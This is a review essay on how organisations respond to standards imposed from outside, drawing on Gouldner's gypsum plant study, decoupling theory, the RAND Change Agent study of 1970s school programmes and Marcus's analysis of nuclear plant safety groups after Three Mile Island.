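# Externally imposed standards in organisations that do not share their goals

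## What it means to impose a standard, and what counts as success

An externally imposed standard is a requirement that an outside body defines and that an organisation must meet, or comes under strong pressure to meet. Governments impose standards through law, funders through grant conditions, and insurers through policy terms. Schools, hospitals, factories, power stations and, more recently, frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) all work under such requirements. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on what AI policy can learn from older industries, notes that a standard may be qualitative or quantitative, regulatory or voluntary, and led by industry or by government. The common difficulty is that the people who must act on a standard usually did not write it. Often they had not noticed the problem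 it addresses, and they may not care about that problem even when somebody points it out.

### Three rules in a gypsum plant

Between 1948 and 1951, the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner and his team studied the General Gypsum Company's Oscar Center plant, a mine with a factory above it. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, Gouldner (1954) found that the same managers and workers treated some rules quite differently from others.

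The plant had a no-smoking rule because its insurers required one, but managers and workers ignored it. Burawoy (1982), in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*, notes that people recognised the rule only when the safety inspector visited. Gouldner called this pattern, in which a rule exists but nobody enforces or obeys it, "mock bureaucracy". The plant's safety rules followed a "representative" pattern, in which management and workers had agreed on the rules and both expected people to keep them. These rules were enforced mainly through education. The rule against absenteeism followed a "punishment-centred" pattern, which Gouldner defined as management regularly trying to enforce a rule that workers resist. The miners underground resisted this rule successfully. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a podcast's account of Gouldner's book, points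 out that workers can also force a rule on reluctant managers.

Among the rules that gave the patterns their names, only one came from outside the plant, and everybody ignored it. This is suggestive, but it is one rule in one plant, and Burawoy has two objections to drawing broad conclusions from it. First, Gouldner derived each pattern from isolated rules and then wrote as if a whole factory could run on any of them. Second, a representative factory would need far more harmony of interests than Oscar Center had. Burawoy argues that workers and managers can agree about safety without managers giving up the right to decide how people work, or workers accepting management's idea of a fair day's work.

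Burawoy's other objection is about causes. In 1948 the lenient plant manager, whom Gouldner calls Old Doug, died, and his successor, Peel, brought in new rules, closer supervision and formal discipline. Gouldner put much of the change down to the succession. Burawoy replies that the plant had seen six successions in 24 years and only the last had threatened the old leniency. At about the time Peel arrived, the company was also installing $1.5 million worth of new machinery and facing stiffer post-war competition. Either might have brought strict rules without a change of manager, and nobody can settle the question from one plant. The study does show that how people respond to rules is not a fixed trait of an organisation, since the same people at the same site obeyed some rules and laughed at others.

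### Goals, and whether anyone sees a problem

People do not always follow rules whose goals they share, so shared goals alone cannot explain the three patterns. The no-smoking rule at Oscar Center failed even though the insurers who imposed it certainly did not want the factory to burn down, and presumably nobody at the plant did either. A plausible reason is that people in the plant did not believe that smoking endangered this particular building.

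An organisation has an internal problem definition when its own staff have come to believe that it has a problem that needs action. Nurses on a hospital ward have one if they count their own infections, find more than they expected and decide to do something about it. The nurses on the next ward may care just as much about patients but be sure that infections are a problem only on other wards. The belief can also exist without the goal. A factory manager may know exactly how much solvent runs into the river and not mind.

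Goals converge when the regulator and the organisation want different ends that happen to call for the same action. Gouldner's safety rules fit this description better than that of a shared goal. Managers could value the rules because accidents interrupt production, and workers because accidents injure them, and both reasons support putting a guard on a machine. Such agreement can be quite solid, but it lasts only while both ends call for the same action. If the guard slows the machine down, managers have less reason to want it, though workers have as much reason as before.

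The distinctions matter because the cases call for different remedies. If people do not want the goal, a penalty or a payment may motivate them. If they want it but see no problem in their own workplace, a penalty is likely to make them comply only when an inspector is present, and evidence from that workplace would probably work better.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call the gap between the no-smoking rule and the smoking "decoupling". The classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its chart of offices and departments, its programmes and stated policies) from what its members do day to day. Field researchers kept finding rules that people broke, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspection systems too vague to coordinate anything. These findings did not fit the conventional theory that organisations build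 formal structure because it coordinates complicated work, so something else had to explain why they kept adding it.

Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations conform to outside expectations to gain legitimacy. Modern societies hold settled views about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department, a research unit or a safety programme. The law, the professions and public opinion back these views, and courts draw on them when deciding what counts as negligence. By installing the expected parts, managers gain support for the organisation and improve its chances of survival, whether or not the parts work. When the parts interfere with efficient work, managers keep them on paper to preserve legitimacy but loosen their connection to daily work. Close inspection would expose this gap, so people rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

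Decoupling, on this argument, requires little bad faith. A manager may install a safety programme because every serious firm has one, believe in it vaguely, and never learn that the night shift ignores it. The argument is a set of theoretical propositions with illustrations, and it explains why decoupling might be common but not why one firm decouples and another does not. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) took up that question in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, using 359 interviews inside and around 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units worked out their own responses without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without being planned. The difference matters to a regulator because a fine may deter a firm that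 decouples deliberately, but it does much less to change a firm with an unintended gap that its own head office cannot see.

Decoupling, as described so far, is a gap between what a policy says and what people do. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this understanding had become too narrow. They observed that growing demands for accountability and transparency had put real pressure on organisations to practise what their policies said. Under that pressure, a further gap becomes important, between the practice and its purpose. Bromley and Powell call the classic gap policy–practice decoupling and the newer one means–ends decoupling, in which staff carry out the policy faithfully but it does not bring about the result that justified it. This can happen with LEED, a standard for environmentally sustainable buildings that Narayanan and colleagues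 examined. Its criteria include water use, carbon emissions and the provision of bicycle parking. An owner who installs bicycle racks that no one uses meets the parking criterion without making the air any cleaner.

Reducing one kind of decoupling may worsen the other. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, discuss an argument by the management scholar Frank Wijen about voluntary environmental and social standards. Wijen argues that in fields where nobody can see clearly which practices cause which results, uniform rules with strong incentives do get people to comply. But uniform rules suit varied conditions badly and leave people little room to adapt their practices to local circumstances. A standard-setter who forces practice into line with policy may therefore push practice further from its purpose. If Wijen is right, a high compliance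 rate is weak evidence of success in the fields where outcomes are hardest to observe. Research has been slow to examine those outcomes. In 2024, *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* still urged scholars of corporate social responsibility to shift from studying whether companies implement their programmes to studying what the programmes do for society and the environment.

### How deeply people accept a rule

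Decoupling describes organisations. In 1958 the social psychologist Herbert Kelman offered a finer scale for the people inside them, with three degrees of accepting outside influence. In compliance, a person goes along to win a reward or escape a penalty. In identification, they go along to maintain a relationship or group membership that matters to them. In internalisation, they accept the content itself because it fits what they already value.

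Kelman argued that each degree lasts under different conditions, and he tested this with Black college students in the spring of 1954, shortly before the United States Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. The students heard a recorded speaker argue that some private Black colleges should stay all-Black even if the Court struck segregation down, a view that most of them opposed. Every group heard the same argument, but the speaker was given a different standing. When he seemed to control money that their college needed, students agreed more on a questionnaire he would see than on an anonymous one. When he seemed to be a fellow student of high standing, they agreed even on the anonymous questionnaire, but their agreement faded when researchers asked again a week or two later in another setting. When he seemed to be an expert, their agreement held up both on the anonymous questionnaire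 and when they were asked again later.

The equivalent test in a workplace is to remove the inspector. Behaviour that rests on compliance should stop soon afterwards, as it did at Oscar Center. Behaviour that rests on identification should continue while the respected foreman or senior nurse is still there, and internalised behaviour should continue after both the inspector and that person have gone. These predictions call for some caution because Kelman measured the opinions of individuals, and an organisation usually contains a mixture: a safety officer who believes in the rule, a foreman who respects the officer, and a crew who comply to keep their jobs.

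Compliance can be enough even when an organisation has not internalised the standard. If a sealed meter on a factory chimney records emissions every minute and the fine for exceeding the limit is large, a factory that merely complies will keep the air as clean as one that believes in the limit. Internalisation matters most where monitoring is expensive or intermittent, or where the rule has to cover situations its drafters did not foresee.

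### Adoption, practice and outcome

Whether an imposed standard has succeeded depends on whether success means adoption (the rule is formally in place), practice (people act on it) or outcome (the harm it targets falls).

An invented example shows how much adoption, practice and outcomes can differ. A county has 50 care homes, whose residents have a total of 400 hip fractures a year. The county requires every home to write a fall-prevention plan, under which staff must look into each bedroom twice a night. All 50 homes write and file the plan, so adoption is 100 per cent. An official who visits after midnight finds that staff make the rounds in 30 homes, so practice is 60 per cent. At the end of the year, the number of fractures is still 400.

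In the 20 homes where nobody makes the rounds, the failure is policy–practice decoupling, and the obvious response is better enforcement. The other 30 homes have a worse problem. Suppose their residents mostly fall in the bathroom after breakfast. The night rounds are then a case of means–ends decoupling, and the county would still count 400 fractures even if it hired enough inspectors to make every home do the rounds.

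Officials who check only the documents would call this rule a complete success, and they may well stop there because documents are easy to count. Formal checks of standards can have the same bias. Narayanan and colleagues give the international definition of conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". If the specified requirement is a plan or a nightly round, a flawless assessment establishes that the plan exists or that the round takes place, but it provides evidence about fractures only if the requirement was about them.

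### What a rule can require

What counts as success depends on how the regulator wrote the rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which the regulator steps in.

A regulator can intervene while the work is being done by prescribing measures, such as fitting a guard or installing a filter. It can instead set the result, such as a limit on chimney emissions, and leave the methods to the firm. It can also intervene earlier, at the planning stage. Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow that plan, but prescribes neither the measures nor the results. Food safety law often works this way, requiring a processor to identify the points in production where contamination could enter, set controls there and keep records.

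Coglianese and Lazer also say when each approach makes sense. Prescribed measures suit an industry whose firms are similar, because one good solution will work for nearly all of them. Required results suit harms that a regulator can measure at reasonable cost. Management-based regulation makes sense when firms differ too much for any single measure to fit and the harm is too rare, delayed or diffuse to measure well. It relies on a firm's own engineers, who know its hazards better than any official does but may have little wish to use that knowledge.

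A measure that was sensible when drafting began may also be out of date by the time organisations have to adopt it. *Repurposing the Wheel* reports speakers from government and industry as saying that a new rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator, passes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. Real regimes also mix the types. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, lets the largest banks choose how much of their funding serves as a buffer against bankruptcy, within a range that the board sets.

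Each type of standard can fail in a different way. A prescribed measure can be in place everywhere and do no good, as with the night rounds. A required result gives people a reason to work on improving the figures instead of reducing the harm. A required plan can be written and then ignored, and plans also make it hardest for a regulator to tell a firm that has thought about its hazards from one that has only submitted a well-written document.

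### The selection effect

Suppose now that a researcher compares the 50 care homes to find out whether following the rule reduces harm. The 30 homes where staff make the night rounds average 6 fractures a year, and the other 20 average 11, so the homes that follow the rule have 45 per cent fewer fractures. The rule did not cause this difference, since the averages were also 6 and 11 in the year before it existed (30 times 6 plus 20 times 11 gives the same 400). The homes with steady staff and attentive managers already had fewer falls, and they were also the ones that carried out the county's instructions.

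The selection effect makes a comparison misleading when the organisations that respond well to a rule already differed from the others. It is clearest in voluntary schemes, where organisations choose whether to join. Compulsion does not remove it, because organisations under the same legal duty still differ in how they carry it out.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required newly licensed American nuclear plants to set up independent safety review groups, which the industry had not sought. Marcus (1988), in *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations*, compared plants that followed the commission's text to the letter with plants that adapted it to their own circumstances. Those that adapted it tended to have stronger safety performance afterwards, but they also tended to have stronger records beforehand. Adapting a rule may make a plant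 safer, or competent plants may have run safely before and after, and regulators may have left their managers alone for that reason. Marcus includes the earlier record in his explanation. He argues that managers with a poor record feel they have little latitude and follow rules to the letter, while a good record gives managers more discretion. He also thinks the response reinforces the record, but the two would be correlated even if the response had no effect of its own.

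Researchers can compare each organisation with its own past, which would have exposed the care homes at once. But if a harm was already falling everywhere, this comparison will make any rule introduced in the meantime look more effective than it was. Adding a group of similar organisations that the rule does not cover corrects for that trend, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. The strongest method is random assignment. If chance alone decides which factories an inspector visits, both groups will contain roughly equal proportions of well-run and badly run factories, and a later difference in injuries larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the visits. Regulators seldom assign inspections at random because they reasonably prefer to send inspectors where they expect trouble.

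## Federal school programmes in the 1970s: outside money and local problems

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the American federal government paid school districts, the local bodies that run public schools, to try new ways of teaching. The government set broad aims, such as bilingual education or ending illiteracy, and districts competed for temporary grants. Officials hoped that districts would continue the new practices at their own expense once the grants ran out. This was a mild way to impose a standard, since no district had to apply, but districts that took the money also accepted the government's aims. McLaughlin (1990), in *The Rand Change Agent Study Revisited*, describes the thinking of the time as a "missing input model", in which officials assumed that schools would improve once they had more money or better ideas.

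### What the RAND researchers measured

From 1973 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied what became of these grants. The federal Office of Education sponsored the work, Paul Berman directed it, and Milbrey McLaughlin was his deputy. The study, usually called the Change Agent study, drew on a survey of 293 local projects in 18 states. Four federal programmes paid for these projects (Berman and Pauly, 1975, *Federal Programs Supporting Educational Change, Vol. 2*). Title III of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act supported innovative projects in general, and Title VII of the same Act supported bilingual teaching. The other two were a career education programme and Right-to-Read, which supported local efforts against illiteracy.

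Berman and McLaughlin (1978) describe two phases of research in *Federal Programs Supporting Educational Change*. The first ran until July 1975 and covered projects in their last or next-to-last year of funding. The second ran from May 1975 to April 1977 and followed Title III and Title VII projects after their funding ended. For another volume in the same series, Berman, McLaughlin and colleagues (1977) surveyed 100 continued Title III projects and did fieldwork in 18 districts.

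McLaughlin's *Innovations in Classroom Organization* (1975) lists the four criteria by which the researchers judged success: how much of the original design the staff put into effect, how far teachers changed their behaviour and attitudes, how far the project met its own goals, and whether staff had absorbed the new practices or expected to keep them after the grant. These criteria mostly measure practice. Children's learning counted only where a project had made it a goal, so a reading project could score well on three of the four criteria even if the children read no better than before. *Implementation of Educational Innovation*, the RAND team's review of its first year, reports that teachers consistently preferred materials they had developed themselves, but that the team had no direct evidence that those materials improved the curriculum.

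The programmes disappointed even by these criteria. McLaughlin wrote that districts adopted many innovations, carried out few successfully, and continued even fewer over the long run.

### Taking the money and solving a problem

In its fieldwork, the RAND team repeatedly saw a contrast between opportunistic projects, which districts took on because money was available, and projects that began from a need the district had already recognised. For example, two districts might send Washington almost identical proposals for a reading programme, one because its teachers had complained for years that children reached the age of ten unable to follow a textbook, and the other because an administrator had noticed that grants were available for reading.

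The team concluded that a federal policy could reach its goals only where the local people who started a project supported it and felt inspired to carry it out. During the grant, the staff responsible for a project usually did not put in the effort it needed unless the superintendent, the central office and the school principals actively backed it. When the grant ended, a project without that backing could not get the resources to continue. These district leaders also had to be committed from the start.

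Berman and colleagues found that most projects that outlived their grants kept a "special" status on smaller budgets, and carried on either as a formality or where individual teachers chose to keep them going. Only a few became part of normal operations in both the district office and the classroom.

Larger grants did not solve this. Expensive projects succeeded no more often than cheap ones, and in the first phase they looked slightly less likely to continue. Paying teachers extra to attend training made no significant difference. Fieldworkers had the impression that teachers would not learn a new skill for money if they saw no professional reason to learn it. *Implementation of Educational Innovation* notes, however, that federal grants were a small part of most districts' budgets, and that a much larger sum, say 30 per cent of the budget, might have had major effects.

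A project that the district would not have chosen may also last if it addresses a problem that families recognise. In six case studies of bilingual projects in *Federal Programs Supporting Educational Change, Vol. III*, Sumner, Endo and colleagues (1975) found that success varied less than they would have expected. They attributed this to the fit between the projects and the needs of the neighbourhoods the schools served, even where the district's objectives were different.

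The contrast between opportunists and problem-solvers is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers learned about motives largely from the participants, and in the first phase they reached them near the end of the grant, when everybody could see how the project was going. A superintendent whose project had succeeded would naturally remember it as the answer to a real need, while one whose project had failed might prefer to say that the district had only wanted the money. The RAND team thought that neither federal nor state officials had an easy way to tell the two motives apart from the original proposals. Proposals mostly reflected how good districts were at writing them, which favoured large and wealthy districts.

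Districts had also chosen their projects, which could produce a selection effect, since capable administrators may be better both at noticing problems and at running projects. Lois-Ellin Datta, of the federal National Institute of Education, compared the study's claims with its evidence in *Damn the Experts and Full Speed Ahead* (1981). Datta argued that the data did not justify the conclusions, and that the case for the unique power of local problem-solving still had to be made empirically. This criticism mattered because the study had become one of the main supports for a shift in federal thinking, away from developing innovations for particular groups of pupils and towards helping schools to solve problems they had identified themselves.

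### Mutual adaptation

The study's best-known idea is "mutual adaptation", in which staff modify a project's methods and objectives to suit their school while learning new ways of working to suit the project. McLaughlin's 1975 paper illustrates it with projects that reorganised classrooms, about 85 of the 293. Several of these tried open education, in which children work alone or in small groups at activities around the room instead of following one lesson from the front.

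Open education came with a philosophy but no manual, so teachers had to adapt it by deciding what it meant in a particular lesson. They wrote their own materials, or assembled them from parts of commercial ones, and tried them in class. Some of each lesson failed, so they compared notes at staff meetings, revised the materials or sometimes the goals, and tried again. Teachers used to addressing thirty children at once also had to learn to keep several groups going, and the school usually needed a new timetable and new ways of reporting on pupils. One project, which McLaughlin calls Sandwood, freed an afternoon a week for staff meetings, and almost all participants named these meetings as one of the main reasons for its success. McLaughlin concedes that writing materials from scratch can look like reinventing the wheel, but she thinks the value lay less in the materials than in what teachers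 learned and in their feeling that the project was theirs.

She compares two open-education projects that had similar resources, support and pupils. At Eastown, staff trained before and throughout the project, developed their own materials, met regularly and kept evaluating their work. The project ran smoothly, met its objectives and was recognised as a national model in its second year, a year before it was theoretically eligible.

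Seaside learned of its funding late, which left little time for planning and none for training beforehand. Later training was patchy and came almost entirely from outside experts. Teachers developed no new materials and tried to adapt their traditional ones. They bought rugs, rearranged the furniture and set up "interest centres", which were tables of activities, but taught much as they always had. The activities should have changed continually, but in many rooms they had not changed for six or seven months. A student teacher remarked that many of the teachers used small groups or individual work only on visitors' day.

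Seaside had adopted open education on paper and in its furnishings, but the staff had cut the project down to fit their existing lessons, which hardly changed. This is decoupling, but mostly without deceit, since McLaughlin judged that the teachers sincerely wanted open education and that many believed they had achieved it. She saw the same result in other schools that skipped adaptation to save time. Their projects either broke down or survived as a formality. Even fairly simple technical projects were implemented superficially if nobody adapted them to the school, and staff did not expect them to outlast the grant.

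Seaside fits poorly with the view that local motives matter most. The project began because the teachers had demanded that "something be done" about existing practice, and their principal had interested them in open education. They had defined the problem themselves and wanted the goal, but they lacked preparation, partly because the funder gave late notice. McLaughlin concluded that commitment was necessary but not sufficient. The comparison, though of only two schools, supports the claim that it was not sufficient. It does not test whether commitment was necessary, because neither staff was unwilling. Most of the classroom projects that she and her colleagues visited relied on volunteers, some of them hand-picked by administrators, and people who disliked the aims or the workload could leave.

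The claim that every successful project went through mutual adaptation is also partly circular. The researchers counted change in teachers' behaviour as part of success, and they defined mutual adaptation partly as new learning by teachers. A project in which teachers changed nothing would therefore have scored badly on success and would not have qualified as mutual adaptation. The more informative part of the claim, and the part that later research challenged most, is that successful projects also changed. This conflicts with the usual assumption that a good programme works best when schools copy it exactly.

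### When the requirement goes away

McLaughlin's 1990 reassessment upheld much of the original study. She still held that what districts and teachers do with a policy affects the result more than its design or funding, and that practice will differ from place to place. She also stood by the study's most quoted line, that policy "cannot mandate what matters", meaning local capacity (the skills, routines and resources for carrying out a change) and the will to use it. In a footnote, she credited the sociologist Mary Metz with the caveat that what policymakers do mandate matters too.

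She gave up the idea that people must want a change at the start. She thought the RAND team had overestimated the importance of initial motivation because of the programmes it happened to study. Many people read the study as proof that imposed change fails, but nearly all of its projects were voluntary from the district's point of view. The sample included nothing that government had forced on schools, such as desegregation, and the researchers had not followed sceptical teachers over time to see whether any changed their minds.

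She drew her evidence from Title I, the large federal programme of extra teaching for disadvantaged children. The programme had required districts to evaluate their projects and to involve parents in planning and governing them, and local educators had objected to both requirements. In 1981 Congress replaced it with Chapter 1, which dropped both. McLaughlin, Shields and Rezabek (1985) studied what the districts did next.

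Parental involvement essentially ended, except in a few districts that had reason to value it. Evaluation continued, in some districts only because they feared that federal auditors would return and ask for it. But most districts that maintained a strong effort did so because they found evaluation useful. They had resisted it as an intrusion and a waste of money, then gradually changed their minds as they learned to carry out evaluations and use the findings, a pattern McLaughlin describes as "belief follows practice".

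This comes close to the test of removing the inspector, and it is unusually fair because one law had imposed both requirements on the same districts and one change in the law lifted both. Differences between good and bad districts therefore cannot easily explain why evaluation outlasted parental involvement. The likeliest explanation is that evaluation gave administrators information they could use, while parental involvement gave other people a say in administrators' decisions. If that is right, people who are compelled to follow a practice for years will come to believe in it only if it is of some use to them.

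McLaughlin gives no count of districts, and the managers' reasons for continuing the evaluations were presumably self-reported. Those who feared the auditors had reason to, since Congress later wrote more detailed evaluation requirements into Chapter 1. A district may also have valued evaluation for its own planning without caring about federal oversight, in which case the two sides had different goals that both favoured evaluation. The survival of the evaluations does not show whether the children learned more as a result.

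McLaughlin also withdrew the study's negative view of outsiders. The consultants and packaged programmes that RAND observed had mostly ignored local conditions. A later study by Crandall and colleagues (1982) found that schools in varied settings could reproduce a project developed elsewhere if they had enough outside support, kept the project's central strategies and adapted the rest.

Slavin (1998), in *Far and Wide*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, went further and declared the RAND study discredited. Robert Slavin had a stake in the question because he had developed Success for All, a packaged reform that more than 1,100 schools were using by then. He argued that teachers will commit themselves to a programme they did not invent as long as they have chosen it freely, and his organisation accepted a school only after at least 80 per cent of its teachers had voted for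 the programme in a secret ballot. But he agreed with RAND that teachers may resist forced reforms or comply only on the surface, and he traced most poor implementation to choices schools had made in haste or under pressure.

The Title I districts do not refute him on that point. They came to value compulsory evaluation only after years of living with it, and a school under pressure to adopt a new programme may abandon it long before then. Schools that pass the ballot do not prove that choice makes a programme work either, because a staff that can reach 80 per cent agreement on anything is probably already easier to lead.

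The school system in Memphis, Tennessee, came closer to a mandate. It began introducing whole-school designs in 1995, and more schools joined each year until every school had chosen one. Slavin cites an independent evaluation of the first two years, in which elementary schools using the designs made substantially larger gains on state tests than a matched comparison group. These gains reflect pupils' learning, which RAND had not measured directly. They do not show whether teachers who would have preferred no design came to believe in the one their school picked. The schools that joined first may also have been the keenest.

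## American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island: one rule, two responses

School districts could turn down a federal grant, but a company that wanted to run a nuclear power station had to do what its regulator required. In 1979 part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Investigators blamed poor organisation as much as faulty equipment, and thought the accident happened partly because staff had not learned from similar events elsewhere. According to Marcus, the number of unsafe events reported by American plants rose from about 90 in 1970 to more than 3,000 a year by the late 1970s, faster than the number of plants grew.

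The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, drew up an action plan of more than 100 items. From September 1980, one item required every newly licensed plant to have an independent safety engineering group. The NRC specifications for one plant call for "at least five, dedicated, full-time engineers located on site". These engineers had to study events at their own plant and warnings from elsewhere, check independently that staff were working correctly, and recommend changes to procedures and equipment.

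The engineers worked at the plant but reported to someone off site who had no role in producing power. An engineer whose boss answers for the plant's output may hesitate to recommend a repair that would stop the reactor, and the separate reporting line removed that pressure. However, the group could only make recommendations, which managers could ignore. The industry had not asked for these groups, which could cost a plant more than half a million dollars a year. Marcus could not find out why the NRC had settled on five engineers.

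### How Marcus classified the plants

At the end of 1981 the United States had 72 licensed nuclear plants. Marcus and his team compared the administrative rules of 24 of them with the NRC's standard text. They included all six plants licensed since the accident and picked the other 18 at random. With the NRC's help, they visited 13 of the 24, including the six new ones, and held 80 open-ended interviews with safety review staff between February and September 1982. The interviews showed that the documents were often incomplete or wrong, so Marcus analysed only the 13 plants the team had visited.

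Marcus called a plant's response rule-bound if it matched the NRC's standard text and autonomous if the plant had customised that text. Plants could customise the text without defying the NRC, which let them propose their own versions and had to approve them. At least three researchers classified the plants independently, and Marcus then showed the results to NRC officials and his interviewees, who agreed with them.

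Of the six plants that had to have a safety group, two copied the NRC's design exactly. Two others were setting up a corporate nuclear safety department under a vice-president, and the remaining two added the five engineers to their existing quality assurance staff. This last arrangement changed the NRC's idea, because quality assurance staff traditionally check whether people follow procedures, and the NRC wanted engineers who would challenge the procedures themselves.

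The requirement did not apply to the other seven plants because they had older licences. Three did roughly what the NRC expected and little more: two attached subcommittees to their part-time safety committees, and one created a single full-time post. Marcus classed these three as rule-bound. Two others made detailed plans for a different kind of safety group and began to staff it. The last two created a group much like the one the NRC required because their managers thought they needed one. Marcus classed these four as autonomous.

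That makes five rule-bound plants and eight autonomous ones. The text of Marcus's first paper gives nine autonomous plants, but this must be a mistake, because the sample had only 13 plants and the paper's tables use eight.

The classification groups autonomous plants that adapted a binding rule with autonomous plants that acted voluntarily, although a regulator would want to distinguish between them. Only six plants were subject to the rule, and they split two to four.

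### The group in the car park

Marcus compares the two plants that copied the NRC's design because they had to, which he calls obedience, with the two that set up a similar group unprompted, which he calls anticipation. The groups were nearly identical on paper. Each had five on-site engineers who reported to someone in the corporate office and spent most of their time on events that might point to improvements.

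At the obeying plants, the group had its offices in a temporary building in the car park, and its members needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. Staff said the group's role was unclear, that it did not fit in with existing practice and that it was unlikely to have much effect. The group still produced many recommendations. One plant manager pointed to a huge stack of them in the corner of his office and held his thumb and forefinger about a quarter of an inch apart to show the interviewer how many the plant had acted on.

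At the anticipating plants, safety review managers said that the engineers had years of operating experience, understood the plant's staff and could tell which problems were significant. Managers accepted their recommendations and had them carried out promptly.

The plants that obeyed would have passed a checklist inspection. They had the right number of engineers and the right reporting line, and the engineers were doing the work the NRC had described. The process broke down only when a recommendation reached someone with the power to act on it. Marcus uses Kelman's terms to argue that organisations need autonomy to move from compliance to internalisation.

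The comparison supports a narrower conclusion. Managers at the anticipating plants had identified the problem themselves and decided that they needed a safety group before they had one. They also had some reason to speak well of a group they had chosen to create. Marcus gives no comparable account of the four plants that were required to have a group and adapted it. Those plants would have been the closest parallel to mutual adaptation in the schools, and the most useful evidence for a regulator on whether flexibility makes an unwanted rule work.

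### The numbers

Plants had to report unsafe events to the NRC, and Marcus used these reports as his main measure of safety. A companion paper, *Responses to Externally Induced Innovation* (Marcus, 1988), added figures for 1983. The table gives the average number of events per plant.

| Average events per plant | 5 rule-bound plants | 8 autonomous plants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-error events, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 | 22.9 |
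| All events, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 | 43.2 |
| All events, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 | 63.9 |
| All events, 1983 | 98.6 | 56.0 | 42.6 |

Rule-bound plants averaged about three times as many human-error events in 1982 as autonomous ones. Marcus's two papers give different standard deviations for these averages (3.2 and 2.3 in one, 6.4 and 4.4 in the other), but the gap is far too large to be chance on either set. The NRC changed its definition of human-error events between 1981 and 1982, so Marcus had no baseline to show whether the gap was already as wide before the safety groups started work.

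Marcus treated 1981 as the year before the new arrangements took effect, so it serves as a baseline for the count of all events. Between 1981 and 1982 the average rose by 16.6 events, or 18 per cent, at the rule-bound plants and fell by 4.1, or 8 per cent, at the autonomous ones. The gap widened by 20.7 events, as one would expect if the autonomous plants were getting more from their safety reviews.

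A year later that widening had disappeared. Between 1981 and 1983, events rose by 6.0 at the rule-bound plants and by 6.6 at the autonomous plants, leaving the gap slightly narrower than at the start. This result is awkward for Marcus, who had included 1983 because new arrangements might take time to show an effect. He could not follow the plants beyond that year because the NRC then required them to report only about a third as many events, and plants were changing their safety review arrangements again.

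The two groups of plants differed much less in the most serious events, those that disabled a major safety system. In Marcus's first paper, these averaged 4.4 at the rule-bound plants and 3.5 at the autonomous ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The companion paper gives 5.0 instead of 4.4.) Such events were so rare that a difference would have been very hard to detect among 13 plants, but they are also the closest measure of what the NRC was trying to prevent.

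### Whether the response made the difference

A plant's 1981 record alone predicted its response in 11 of the 13 cases, so a selection effect is a serious possibility. Marcus tried to separate the influence of the record from that of the response with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He estimated that, among plants with the same number of events in 1981, a rule-bound plant had about 40 more events in 1982 than an autonomous one. His estimate for 1983 was about 42, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

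This seems to contradict the table, where the plants' paths from 1981 to 1983 hardly differ, but the two methods treat the plants' earlier records differently. Subtracting the 1981 figure assumes that a plant's earlier excess would have carried over in full. In the 1983 regression, the 1981 figure added almost nothing once Marcus controlled for the plant's response, so the method attributed nearly the whole gap to the response. Neither treatment is obviously right, and 13 plants are too few to decide between them because the earlier record and the response were so closely correlated. Marcus acknowledges that he could not completely separate the effects of the earlier record and the response, and that his interpretation "does not establish causality".

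Marcus ruled out some simpler explanations. Eight of the plants had large reactors of the same type from the same manufacturer, and among these the four rule-bound plants still averaged 112 events in 1982, against 48.5 at the four autonomous ones. Idle time did not explain the difference either, since the autonomous plants generated 62 per cent of their possible output and the others 59 per cent. But the autonomous plants belonged to more profitable utilities and had been running for 8.5 years on average, compared with 4.4 for the others. New plants have early operating problems, and the NRC imposed extra reporting requirements on them. Marcus's result held after adjustments for age and profit, but a calculation with six explanatory factors and 13 plants is weak evidence.

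Marcus may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from the reports because, as he notes, some plants reported events more readily than others. A manager who follows every rule to the letter may well report every event too, in which case rule-bound plants would look more dangerous than they were. The NRC also rated plant management from 1 (best) to 3, and these ratings did not depend on the reports. They averaged 1.9 at the rule-bound plants and 1.6 at the autonomous ones. The autonomous plants did better, as expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the ratings rested on impressions from short visits.

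### The vicious cycle

Marcus combined the findings into a theory of two cycles. In the vicious cycle, a plant has many unsafe events, and the NRC becomes less willing to approve departures from its standard text. Literal compliance also protects the plant's managers, who can say they did what the NRC told them to if something goes wrong. They install a safety group that nobody in the plant wanted or helped to design, they ignore its advice, and the unsafe events continue. In the beneficent cycle, a plant with a good record keeps its discretion, designs a group that suits it, listens to the group and keeps its good record.

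If this is right, a new safety rule helps the most dangerous plants least. Marcus thought poor performers would probably improve if the NRC gave them more freedom, but that their poor records made the NRC unlikely to do so. He advised regulators to be wary of companies that strictly obey the law.

A regulator could not safely act on this advice without knowing which way the causation runs. Loosening the rules at a bad plant would make it safer if literal compliance causes accidents, but if bad management causes both, it would give more discretion to the people least fit to use it. The NRC was already moving in the opposite direction. According to its *Task I.B.2*, one aim of its action plan was to assess plants' performance so that it could shift inspectors to where they were most needed. That is an ordinary and sensible policy, but on Marcus's theory it might worsen the cycle if closer inspection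 led managers to follow the rules more literally.

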